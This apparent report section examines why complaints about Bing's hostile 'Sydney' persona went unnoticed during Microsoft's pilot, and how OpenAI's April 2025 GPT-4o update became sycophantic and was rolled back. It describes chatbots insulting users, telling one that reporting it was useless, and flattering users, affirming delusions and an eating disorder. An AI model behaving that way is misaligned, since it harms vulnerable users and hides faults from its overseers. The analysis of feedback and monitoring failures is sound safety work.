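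Microsoft reported in its post about the cap that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns, and that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If trouble usually starts after 15 questions, most users would never see it. These figures describe the February 2023 preview, so we can only guess that people in the pilot also kept their chats short, though the guess is reasonable because they were using a search engine.

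Even a small share of chats can amount to a large number. At least 1,000 of every 100,000 chats in the preview were long enough to be risky by Microsoft's own account. Some hostile replies also came early in a conversation, as seems to have happened in the argument over *Avatar 2*. Short chats probably reduced the number of people who encountered the persona, but they didn't protect everyone.

Perhaps few pilot users tried to provoke Sydney. Microsoft wrote that the chatbot's change of tone required "a lot of prompting", so most users wouldn't run into it. After the launch, many people went looking for it. Journalists asked the chatbot about its codename, its feelings and its critics, which testers who wanted a search result had little reason to do. This explanation fits the timing, but nobody has published a comparison of how pilot users and preview users wrote to Sydney.

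Gwern suggested that web search also made a difference. After the launch, the chatbot could find articles and posts about its own bad behaviour and continue in the same style, while during the pilot there were almost none to find. The conversation at Tom's Hardware is consistent with this, because the chatbot complained about particular publications that had written about it. The idea is plausible but remains Gwern's inference, and the rude replies in November show that the chatbot could become hostile without press coverage.

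Parakhin said the team was looking for other problems, so this explanation rests on one executive's account. A team checking whether answers are accurate and whether attackers can extract private data could file an insulting transcript as a wrong answer. It is less clear why "RAI issues" did not cover abuse of users. Gwern thought that Microsoft's filters had learned to catch obvious problems such as violence but missed Sydney's stranger behaviour. This was his interpretation of a public presentation by Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering for the project, and not something she said about the pilot.

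**Complaints in the wrong place.** The November thread is direct evidence that $r$ was below one, because the complaint existed and Parakhin did not know about it. A representative read the post and replied, so accounts that describe the forum as unwatched aren't quite right. She apparently didn't know that Bing was testing a chatbot, which is understandable because Microsoft had barely publicised the trial. Whether she passed the complaint on is not public. Matsakis thought that executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but that they should have expected trouble anyway, because Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, Tay, had begun posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

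The thread also suggests that a hostile persona can reduce the number of complaints. The chatbot told this user that reporting it was useless and that nobody would believe them. The user reported it anyway, but others might have left without doing so, and the complaints that did arrive don't show how many.

These explanations can all be true. If the new model reached Indian testers only in the second half of 2022, few of them had long arguments with it, and their complaints went to support staff who had never heard of Sydney, then a team could easily go months without a report. Only the lost complaint is certain to have kept a known warning from the team. Microsoft could have fixed this with little effort by telling its support staff about the test and asking them to forward anything that mentioned it.

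### Warnings that did not depend on users

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology, but Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway. According to passages Gwern quoted, OpenAI said the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

The warning came too near the end of the pilot to explain why the team missed complaints during it, but it is relevant to how surprised Microsoft should have been in February. Gwern concluded that Microsoft had ignored an explicit warning and that Parakhin's tweets were disingenuous. The first conclusion goes somewhat beyond the report, because Microsoft may have weighed the warning and decided that the risk was acceptable. The second depends on what Parakhin himself had heard, which is not public. Still, a warning from the people who built the model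 gave Microsoft good reason to read some long conversations, whatever users were saying.

Microsoft defended the launch by arguing that only real users could have revealed the problem. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* (2023) mentioned a "handful of cases" and said that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. Ribas wrote that his team had learned more from two weeks with real users than from several months in the lab.

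Testers who follow a script probably don't spend two hours arguing with a search engine. But the pilot in India was also a test with real users, and one of them found the problem and wrote it down. The launch brought the problem to Microsoft's attention when the pilot had not, partly because far more people were paying attention and they published what they saw in newspapers and on social media, where the company couldn't overlook it. Within the first ten days, Microsoft acknowledged the behaviour and capped the chats.

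Microsoft could also have run long conversations on purpose before the launch. It knew from its own records how long chats could get, and testers could have continued some of them to 30 turns while trying to start a quarrel. This option is easier to see in hindsight, now that length is known to matter.

### No evidence that ratings trained the persona

Sydney is a case of failed monitoring. No known source shows that thumbs-up ratings trained the chatbot to be hostile or manipulative.

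The November replies came before the preview, so the ratings behind the 71% figure can't have created the persona. Ratings from the pilot could have done so in principle, but only if Microsoft collected them, trained the new model on them, and found that users rated hostile replies higher than polite ones. There is no public evidence that any of this happened.

Microsoft said it wanted feedback from the preview to improve Prometheus. Windows Central wrote in February 2023 that the company was still using data from reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve the chat. Neither statement links thumbs-up clicks to the hostile behaviour. If anything, Microsoft was trying to use feedback to remove it.

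Gwern himself proposed the opposite, that the persona came from too little training on human judgements. He suggested that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly trained on sample dialogues, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that OpenAI had given ChatGPT. He later wrote that events had proved him right. Microsoft has confirmed that the model was GPT-4, but did not say in its April 2023 document that it had skipped this training. That part of the hypothesis remains an inference from the chatbot's behaviour and from reports such as the Wall Street Journal's.

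Another commenter in the same discussion noticed that Sydney was strikingly bad at flattery. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups would more likely agree with a user about the date than call them rude. Gwern replied that Sydney was fairly polite until someone started an argument, so the observation is only a hint. But it fits the other evidence, which gives no sign that users were rewarding the persona. The person who complained about it in November, on a forum that Microsoft ran, disliked it intensely.

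## Whether cultural differences hid the complaints

The evidence that cultural differences hid the complaints is indirect, and the explanation remains a conjecture. Microsoft's pilot ran mostly in India and Indonesia, and the hostile persona became news only after people elsewhere got access. Users in those two countries may have given feedback in a way that Microsoft misread, but nobody involved in the pilot appears to have said so publicly, and Parakhin offered no theory about how people there complain.

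Some users in the pilot did object, so the simplest version of the cultural explanation, that nobody complained, is false. The Indian user who started the November thread called the chatbot rude, in plain English, on Microsoft's forum. Futurism's *Beta Busted* describes complaints there from more than one tester.

### Four versions of the idea

"Cultural differences" could mean at least four things, and each would have left different traces in Microsoft's records.

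| Version | What the records would show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Users rated politely or kept silent | Few thumbs-downs on hostile replies, even from users who then left for good | Ask a random sample of users, in private, what they thought of those replies |
| Users found the persona acceptable or entertaining | Thumbs-ups, long chats and return visits | Ask the same private question and see whether the answers are favourable |
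| Users complained in ways or places the team did not recognise | Complaints in forums, inside chats, or in languages the team did not search | Search all of those records and compare them with the ratings |
| Microsoft discounted the complaints | Reports that staff read and then closed | Compare how staff handled the same complaint from different countries |

A polite user who gives a thumbs-up to a reply they disliked would raise the persona's approval, while a silent user would add no rating, leaving approval to depend on the users who did click. A polite thumbs-up looks the same as a sincere one in the ratings, so the test has to include a private question.

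Enjoying hostile replies could also keep users outside India and Indonesia from reporting them. Users of the February 2023 preview complained when Microsoft capped the length of chats, and some of them presumably liked arguing with Sydney. A cultural explanation would need evidence that people in the pilot markets enjoyed the same hostile replies more than people elsewhere did, and nobody has published that comparison.

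The best-supported explanation is that complaints went to the wrong place, which may have had little to do with culture. In a reply that Willison quotes, the chatbot told the Indian user, "You cannot feedback me anything", and the user took the matter to the forum. The support representative who answered would probably have been just as confused by the same post from an American. Culture or language would matter more if testers had complained in Hindi or Indonesian and the team had searched only English text, or if testers had expressed annoyance as a joke. Either could have happened, but there is no public evidence that it did.

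No public record shows that Microsoft staff read a complaint and discounted it because it came from India. Microsoft reacted much faster in February, but by then a New York Times columnist was among the people complaining, so the difference in speed can't show how the company weighs complaints from ordinary users in different countries.

A rough calculation shows how strong politeness would have to be to explain the silence. Suppose that users elsewhere, meeting the same persona equally often, would have sent ten complaints that reached the team. If pilot users complained half as often, the team would expect five. Assuming that complaints arrive independently, the chance of receiving none is

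$$e^{-5} \approx 0.7\%$$

Pilot users would have had to complain about one fourteenth as often as users elsewhere for there to be an even chance of no complaints. But if only one complaint would be expected from users elsewhere, halving the rate raises the chance of receiving none from 37% to 61%. So a moderate difference in how readily people complain could help hide a rare persona, but would be unlikely to hide a common one.

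### How researchers measure rating habits

A response style is a person's or group's habitual way of using a rating scale, whatever they are rating. The two that matter most here are acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and extreme responding, a tendency to choose the ends of the scale.

One way to measure acquiescence is to put opposite statements in the same questionnaire, such as "I enjoy meeting new people" and "I dislike meeting new people". Someone who agrees with both is probably agreeing out of habit. A simple index is the share of such pairs in which a person agrees with both statements. For extreme responding, the usual index is

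$$\frac{\text{answers at either end of the scale}}{\text{all answers}}$$

so a person who ticks 1 or 5 on 12 of 20 five-point questions scores 0.6. Researchers spread the questions over unrelated topics, because someone who holds strong views on one subject would otherwise look like an extreme responder.

People in different countries use rating scales differently, but not always enough to matter. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared more than 5,000 school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often, while the Americans chose the ends. These differences were generally small and had little effect on how the countries' average answers compared.

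*The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles* (Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues, 2005) compared response styles across 19 countries using psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural scores. Habitual agreement was less common in countries that scored higher on individualism and in those that scored higher on power distance, which is how far people accept unequal power. Extreme responding was more common in countries with higher power distance.

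These results give conflicting predictions for the pilot. Hofstede originally scored India at 48 for individualism and Indonesia at 14, compared with 91 for the United States, which suggests that Indians and Indonesians should agree more readily than Americans. But he scored India at 77 and Indonesia at 78 for power distance, compared with 40 for the United States, which suggests that they should agree less readily. Their high power distance also predicts more extreme answers, which could be harsh ratings as easily as generous ones. The individualism scores alone therefore don't show that these users were too polite to complain.

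Harzing (2006), in *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research*, compared 26 countries and found that people chose the middle of the scale more often when a questionnaire was in English and the extremes more often when it was in their native language. The same Indian tester might therefore use a scale differently in English and in Tamil.

National averages are also a poor guide to a few early users of an experimental search chatbot. Those users probably differed from most people in their country in age, education and interest in technology, all of which could affect how they rate things.

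### Why survey habits may not carry over to a thumbs button

Researchers ask every survey respondent every question, and most people answer most of them. Most chatbot users ignore the thumbs button, so the most important habit is whether they click at all, which the standard indices of response style don't measure.

Users can also choose only thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Every click is at an end of the scale, so extreme responding has no clear meaning. Users aren't asked to agree with a statement, so acquiescence would have to take another form, perhaps a thumbs-up for any reply that isn't plainly bad. People who would tick the midpoint of a five-point survey scale might choose a thumb or might not click. If they don't click, the habit that makes their survey answers look moderate would reduce the number of chatbot ratings.

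Users may still be polite when they rate a chatbot, even though nobody is there to offend. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate it. People gave more favourable answers when the same computer asked for the evaluation than when they answered on paper or on a different computer. A thumbs button under a chatbot's reply is similar to having the same computer ask. The researchers worked in the United States, so reluctance to criticise a machine directly is not unique to Asia. However, the experiment predates chatbots that insult people, and users may feel less need to be polite to those.

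People may also have different ideas of what the button is for. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which examined ChatGPT's feedback features and surveyed early users, argues that the features encourage simple, frequent feedback about the model's performance and discourage discussion among users. If people take a thumbs-down to mean "this answer is wrong", they may not use it to report that the chatbot frightened them. Indian and American users could both understand the button this way, and a developer who looked only at the ratings would then miss complaints from both.

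### Direct evidence on chatbots

Studies of chatbots avoid some of these problems, though none of those described here tested a hostile persona in India or Indonesia. In one of the broadest, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded about 8,000 of their conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening message, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each reply from 1 to 100. The ranking of the models depended partly on who rated them.

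This shows that a developer can reach a different conclusion by asking different people. It is weaker evidence about national culture, because participants chose many of their own topics and a model may do better on some topics than others. Participants also wrote in English, so the study leaves out many of the people whose feedback a developer is most likely to misread.

PRISM's design can account for some people scoring more generously than others. If one participant gives two replies 80 and 70 and another gives them 50 and 40, they still agree about which reply is better and by how much. A thumbs-up on a single reply doesn't allow that comparison. If both people click thumbs-up for any reply they would score above 60, the first approves of both replies and the second approves of neither.

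*Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on how people react to a chatbot's style. Jihye Lee of the University of Texas at Austin and her colleagues had 394 people in the United States and 401 in China each read a conversation in which someone asked ChatGPT for help with anxiety or depression. The researchers varied whether the replies contained emojis, whether the person shared feelings or asked practical questions, and whether the conversation had one turn or several.

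Emojis lowered Americans' ratings of information quality. When the person in the transcript was sharing painful feelings, emojis also made Americans less willing to use such a service. Longer conversations raised American ratings in every category. Chinese ratings were higher overall and stayed the same whatever the researchers changed.

The Chinese participants may not have minded emojis. Their answers also often reached the top of the scale, which the researchers acknowledged may have hidden small changes in opinion. Someone who slightly preferred the plain version could still have given both versions the maximum score of 5. A general habit of giving high ratings could also produce this pattern. The averages Petrova reports don't distinguish between these explanations.

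The translation is another reason for caution, because Chinese participants judged replies that differed somewhat from those ChatGPT would normally give them. ChatGPT gave longer replies in Chinese, so the researchers had it translate the English replies instead, and three bilingual speakers checked the translations.

The risk to a developer is the same whichever explanation is right. A company that tested the emojis only on the Chinese participants would have seen high, steady ratings and no sign of the American reaction. Something like this could have happened with Sydney, but the experiment doesn't show that it did, because the participants were in China, they read other people's conversations, and the chatbot was meant to be helpful.

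### Two countries with the same quality

An invented example shows how a developer can handle different rating habits. In countries A and B, users find 80% of replies satisfactory, and they rate 1% of those replies. They rate 2% of unsatisfactory replies in A but 0.5% in B. An update then introduces a hostile persona, and the share of satisfactory replies falls to 70% in both countries.

| | Approval before | Approval after | Fall |
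|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 66.7% | 53.8% | 12.8 points |
| Country B | 88.9% | 82.4% | 6.5 points |

Before the update, approval differs by 22 points between the two countries although quality is identical. If the developer investigates whenever a country's approval is below 70%, it will constantly investigate A but never B. Even after the update, approval in B is still much higher than it was in A before the update.

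Comparing each country with its own baseline solves most of this. Both countries have fallen below their usual level, so the developer has a reason to read conversations from both. The fall in B still looks half as large, but that difference disappears if the developer works with odds, the number of thumbs-ups for each thumbs-down. The formula for approval given earlier can be rearranged as

$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{Q}{1-Q} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

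where the last fraction compares how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate. If a country's rating habits stay the same, that fraction cancels when the developer divides the odds after the update by the odds before it. In A the odds fall from 2 to about 1.17, and in B from 8 to about 4.67. Both have fallen by 42%.

The adjustment fails if the baseline already includes the problem. Suppose instead that everyone in both countries is equally likely to rate a reply, but the persona has been active in B from the first day. Users find 80% of replies satisfactory in A and 60% in B, so approval is also 80% and 60%. A developer who subtracts each country's usual approval gets zero for both and sees no problem, despite a real difference of 20 points.

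The developer can't tell from ratings alone which situation it is in. Approval of 60% could also come from a country where 80% of replies are satisfactory and dissatisfied users rate about 2.7 times as often as satisfied ones. To find out, the developer could ask randomly chosen users in both countries to judge the same polite, curt and hostile replies, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. If users in B rate all three higher than users in A do, they are probably more generous raters. If they rate only the hostile reply higher, they probably mind hostility less. Translation can distort the comparison, because a sentence that is curt in one language may be ordinary in another.

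If Microsoft kept its records, it could run a version of the before-and-after test by comparing Indian ratings from before and after Sydney's new model arrived. Steady national habits can't explain a sudden change at that point. A drop in approval would mean the ratings did contain a warning. If approval didn't drop, the persona may have been too rare to move the average, or users who encountered it may have left without rating. Politeness could also have hidden the problem, but only if users were more polite about insults than about ordinary mistakes, because a constant level of politeness would affect both sets of ratings equally.

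Microsoft's preview had testers in more than 169 countries, but the company published a single approval figure of 71% for all of them, which can't show whether cultural differences hid complaints. A combined figure can also change when the chatbot doesn't. Suppose approval is 66.7% in country A and 88.9% in country B, both before and after an update. If each country supplies half of the ratings before the update, combined approval is 77.8%. If A's share then grows to 90%, combined approval falls to 68.9%.

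### The story about Croatian

A popular story describes the opposite mistake, in which a developer treats users' harsh rating habits as evidence of bad output. In the story, a GPT model stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users gave it too many thumbs-downs. The translation company Ciklopea repeats it in *Lost in Translation* as "a popular story from the AI community", without naming a developer, model or date. The story has not been traced to an earlier source, and no developer is known to have confirmed it, so it is an anecdote.

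It still usefully challenges a common assumption. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That may be true for most users, but it could still mislead developers about groups that click thumbs-down more readily than others.

Cultural differences in how people rate replies could plausibly lead a chatbot to switch languages. Suppose that 80% of ratings on English replies are thumbs-ups, compared with 60% on Croatian replies of equal quality. A reward model trained on those ratings learns to predict lower approval for Croatian replies. The chatbot then generates two replies to a question in Croatian. One is in good Croatian and gets a predicted approval of 0.70, 10 points above the norm for that language. The other is a mediocre reply in English and gets 0.75, 5 points below the English norm. Reinforcement learning favours the English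 reply, and after enough such cases the chatbot may answer Croatian questions in English.

Subtracting each group's baseline before training would prevent this, because the Croatian reply would then score +0.10 and the English one −0.05. The problem also can't arise if the chatbot's replies to that question are all in Croatian, since the low baseline then affects them equally. So this explanation requires both a reward model that penalises the language itself and a chatbot that sometimes replies in another.

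But the Croatian users may have been right. Ciklopea complains that AI systems mix up the South Slavic languages, and gives as an example a Croatian sentence with one word in Serbian Cyrillic. If such replies were common, the high rate of thumbs-downs accurately reflected bad Croatian. A developer who attributed that rate to national habit and adjusted the ratings to remove it would have hidden a real fault.

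The same subtraction would do less damage in training. It changes the score of every Croatian reply by the same amount, so a reply in clean Croatian still scores higher than one with Cyrillic mixed in, and the chatbot can still learn to write the language better. To find out how good the chatbot's Croatian is, the developer would have to ask people who read Croatian.

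## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Microsoft's team had missed at least one tester's complaint about Sydney, but the test users of this update were pleased, and OpenAI took their approval as a reason to launch. OpenAI had also used ratings from ChatGPT users to train the model.

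OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out just after the rollback and blames too much focus on "short-term feedback". The second, a longer report published on 2 May, is the source of most of the public detail about training and testing.

### What changed in training

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, the company fine-tunes a model on ideal replies from people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Engineers often test small adjustments separately and then combine them in one model.

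The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data. The public list of changes includes the phrase "among others", so it is incomplete. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on what a user told it in earlier chats.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which flattering replies score higher when the user reward has enough weight, but OpenAI hasn't said what its primary signal measured.

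It is also unclear how new it was to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The short report says that OpenAI already trained its models with signals such as these, while the 2 May report says that the update "introduced an additional reward signal" from them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for example to choose replies for the model to imitate. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two replies. So users' approval had probably shaped the model before.

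### What the new version told people

One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another said they felt like both a god and a prophet. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of a course on training language models, quotes the reply, which began "That's incredibly powerful" and treated the claim as a serious spiritual step. Bloomberg reported a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger. ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

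OpenAI said that, as well as complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It said this could be dangerous for people who were unwell or who relied on the chatbot emotionally.

Some of the best-known examples came from people who were trying to get the model to respond badly. They show that it could produce such responses, but nobody has published how often it did so in ordinary use.

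### The checks before launch

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts without live users. They covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, even on the tests of behaviour. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, so a model that called an ordinary user's bad plan brilliant could pass all of them.

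Staff who knew the Model Spec well also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to the 2 May report, testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had said the new version felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

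The two accounts can both be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI says staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But if the Times's sources are right, the testers had identified the problem more precisely than the word "off" suggests.

Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these with small groups of users, and one version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its report, OpenAI says only that the users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and gives no figures.

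Choosing the candidate that does best in an A/B test is a mild form of optimising for approval. If one candidate is more flattering than the others and users enjoy flattery, the test will tend to select it, even if no thumbs-up ratings were used in training. User approval could therefore have favoured flattery during training, in the choice among candidates and again in the decision to launch.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI hadn't yet made that work part of its launch checks. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, so OpenAI could have had one too.

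### Why the users' approval won

OpenAI said the update had done well in evaluations and A/B tests, and that it had to decide whether to hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Described that way, the decision sounds like a lot of data against a hunch. But the A/B test was poor evidence on the question that the testers had raised. If users like flattery, a sycophantic update will do well in an A/B test, and so will a good one. What matters is how much more likely each result is if the update is sycophantic than if it is sound:

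$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{sycophantic})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{sound})}$$

Suppose that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, so the odds are 1 to 9, and that sycophantic updates win their A/B tests 90% of the time and sound ones 60% of the time. A win then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance that the update is sycophantic from 10% to about 14%. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about half of all sycophantic updates but only a tenth of sound ones. If they feel uneasy about an update that won its test, the odds are multiplied by a further five, and the chance rises to about 45%.

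These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that users and testers react independently to a given update. The testers' warning could be much weaker evidence with different numbers, for example if they felt uneasy about most updates. OpenAI hasn't published the testers' track record. But as long as flattery helps a model win A/B tests, a good result in one isn't a reason to dismiss a warning about flattery.

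OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, and that HH did well on it. OpenAI's explanation of the launch doesn't mention return visits, and outsiders can't tell whether they counted for more than the ratings.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints about the flattery started immediately. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as expected.

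Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each chat, to quickly reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Oddly, the public quickly objected to a model that test users had preferred. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, so a quieter majority may have enjoyed it or not minded. A compliment may also seem less charming once a user has seen screenshots of strangers receiving the same one. OpenAI says it looked at user feedback that weekend, but it hasn't said whether the share of thumbs-downs rose. The ratings may never have reflected the problem, even with the whole user base supplying them.

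The rollback didn't restore a neutral chatbot either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

### Whether the thumbs signal caused it

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the rollback, teams at OpenAI examined what had gone into HH and traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users liked. This is the most direct evidence against the thumbs signal. It fits what happened at Meta, where a modest reward for hearts changed a chatbot's personality. Of the three changes OpenAI named, it describes only the thumbs data as a reward signal, so that change is the most likely to have diluted another reward signal.

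But the newspaper doesn't explain how the teams reached their conclusion. They could have retrained HH without the thumbs data and compared the two models, or inferred it from the list of changes. No public experiment separates the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes.

Even with such an experiment, it might be hard to name one cause. Suppose that, in a test, the old model praises bad plans 10% of the time and the model with all three changes does so 40% of the time.

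| Change | Praise if this is the only change made | Praise if this is the only change left out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs signal | 16% | 16% |
| Memory | 14% | 18% |
| Fresher data | 12% | 20% |

In this invented case, adding the thumbs signal to the old model accounts for 6 of the 30 points, while removing it from the new model eliminates 24. An engineer who tried only that removal would blame the thumbs signal, but removing memory instead would have eliminated 22 points, so memory could also have been blamed. The three changes are much worse together than their separate effects would suggest, which is roughly what OpenAI described and would also explain why separate tests of each change gave no warning.

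OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. It has not explained how fresher data might have contributed.

MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers early on to a change in the system prompt that may have been responsible. OpenAI's emergency edit to the prompt softened the behaviour, so the prompt had some influence. But OpenAI replaced the model anyway, and neither of its reports lists the prompt as a cause.

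Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who had been surprised by Sydney, offered a rival explanation, which Sean Goedecke quotes on his blog. Parakhin said people reacted badly to critical descriptions of themselves in the profiles that a chatbot's memory had built up, and that this led to what he called "extreme sycophancy RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). If he is right, developers softened the chatbot on purpose. Parakhin didn't work at OpenAI, and nothing in the company's reports supports his explanation, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own account.

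Some later papers leave out OpenAI's caution about the cause. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on how sycophantic chatbots affect novices, says that OpenAI attributed the problem to the new thumbs signal. It quotes OpenAI's line about weakening the primary reward, but that line referred to all the update's changes together.

The thumbs signal probably contributed to the problem, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to blame its own use of feedback if the signal had played no part. It is much less certain that the update would have been fine without the signal.

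### Flattery and harm before the update

The April changes alone don't easily explain the sycophancy, because GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was already sycophantic. GG came out about a month before the update that added the thumbs reward, so that reward could explain why HH was worse than GG but not why GG was sycophantic. Users' approval may have shaped GG through their side-by-side choices, but this is an inference from the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

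OpenAI had also received a warning from satisfied users in March, when Altman and other leaders got a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Parakhin had similarly said that his team at Microsoft was busy checking for other problems.

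Two lawsuits involve conversations from the same period. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that GPT-4o confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ, and that it answered in the role of God when he asked for help on 28 March 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* dates his final conversation to 11 April, two weeks before the update.

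Courts have not established these allegations. If they are accurate, GPT-4o could do serious harm before HH existed, so they are not evidence of the April thumbs signal's effects. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases.

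Other legal actions don't settle the question. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 challenges the safety testing before GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 (Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*), which was a different decision from releasing the April 2025 update. In October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage trust and can reinforce dangerous beliefs (Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)).

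A subpoena from New York's attorney general may prove more useful. It demands documents on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and also mentions sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. Internal test results could show whether removing the thumbs signal fixed the model, but none are public.

### Whether to train on ratings at all

Several critics thought OpenAI had drawn too narrow a lesson. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, wrote that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. He also praised the company for publishing the details.

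Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that where a reward comes from matters more than how heavily it is weighted. Reinforcement learning tends to find shortcuts to whatever it rewards. With a maths test, the shortcut is a wrong answer that passes, which is a nuisance, but with user feedback the shortcut is to manipulate users. Shear concluded that developers should never take the reward signal from users.

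Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noticed that the 2 May report doesn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. He wanted OpenAI to use them only for assessment, and carefully. That would have removed them from HH's training, but the A/B test that got HH launched already used ratings for assessment. Mowshowitz also warned that A/B tests favour flattery, and proposed letting expert testers block a launch until someone explains their unease.

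John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the critics' case some support. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes him as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the reply. InstructGPT's annotators mostly judged replies to other people's prompts, so when a reply praised the prompt writer's ideas, it usually wasn't praising the annotator. A user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is nearly always judging a reply to their own message.

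OpenAI responds that user ratings are "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This is reasonable, within limits. Users notice broken code and misunderstood questions that an annotator would miss, and a developer who ignored all ratings would lose that information.

But the defence is about thumbs-downs, so it doesn't answer Lowe's objection, which was about thumbs-ups. A developer could try to keep the useful half of the feedback by training only on thumbs-downs. That would remove the reward for lavish praise, but it might still teach the model to avoid disagreeing, since people also click thumbs-down on replies that are correct but unwelcome.

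Dropping user ratings wouldn't end sycophancy, because paid annotators can also prefer answers that agree with them. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. This makes the thumbs button less likely to be the root cause, but adding another reward for pleasing people is still risky.

### A persona that people liked

Forwarding complaints might have helped Microsoft, but it would have done little for OpenAI before the launch, because the people in charge received the A/B test results and those were favorable. They needed someone to ask whether users' approval showed that the chatbot was good, and the Model Behavior team more or less asked that.

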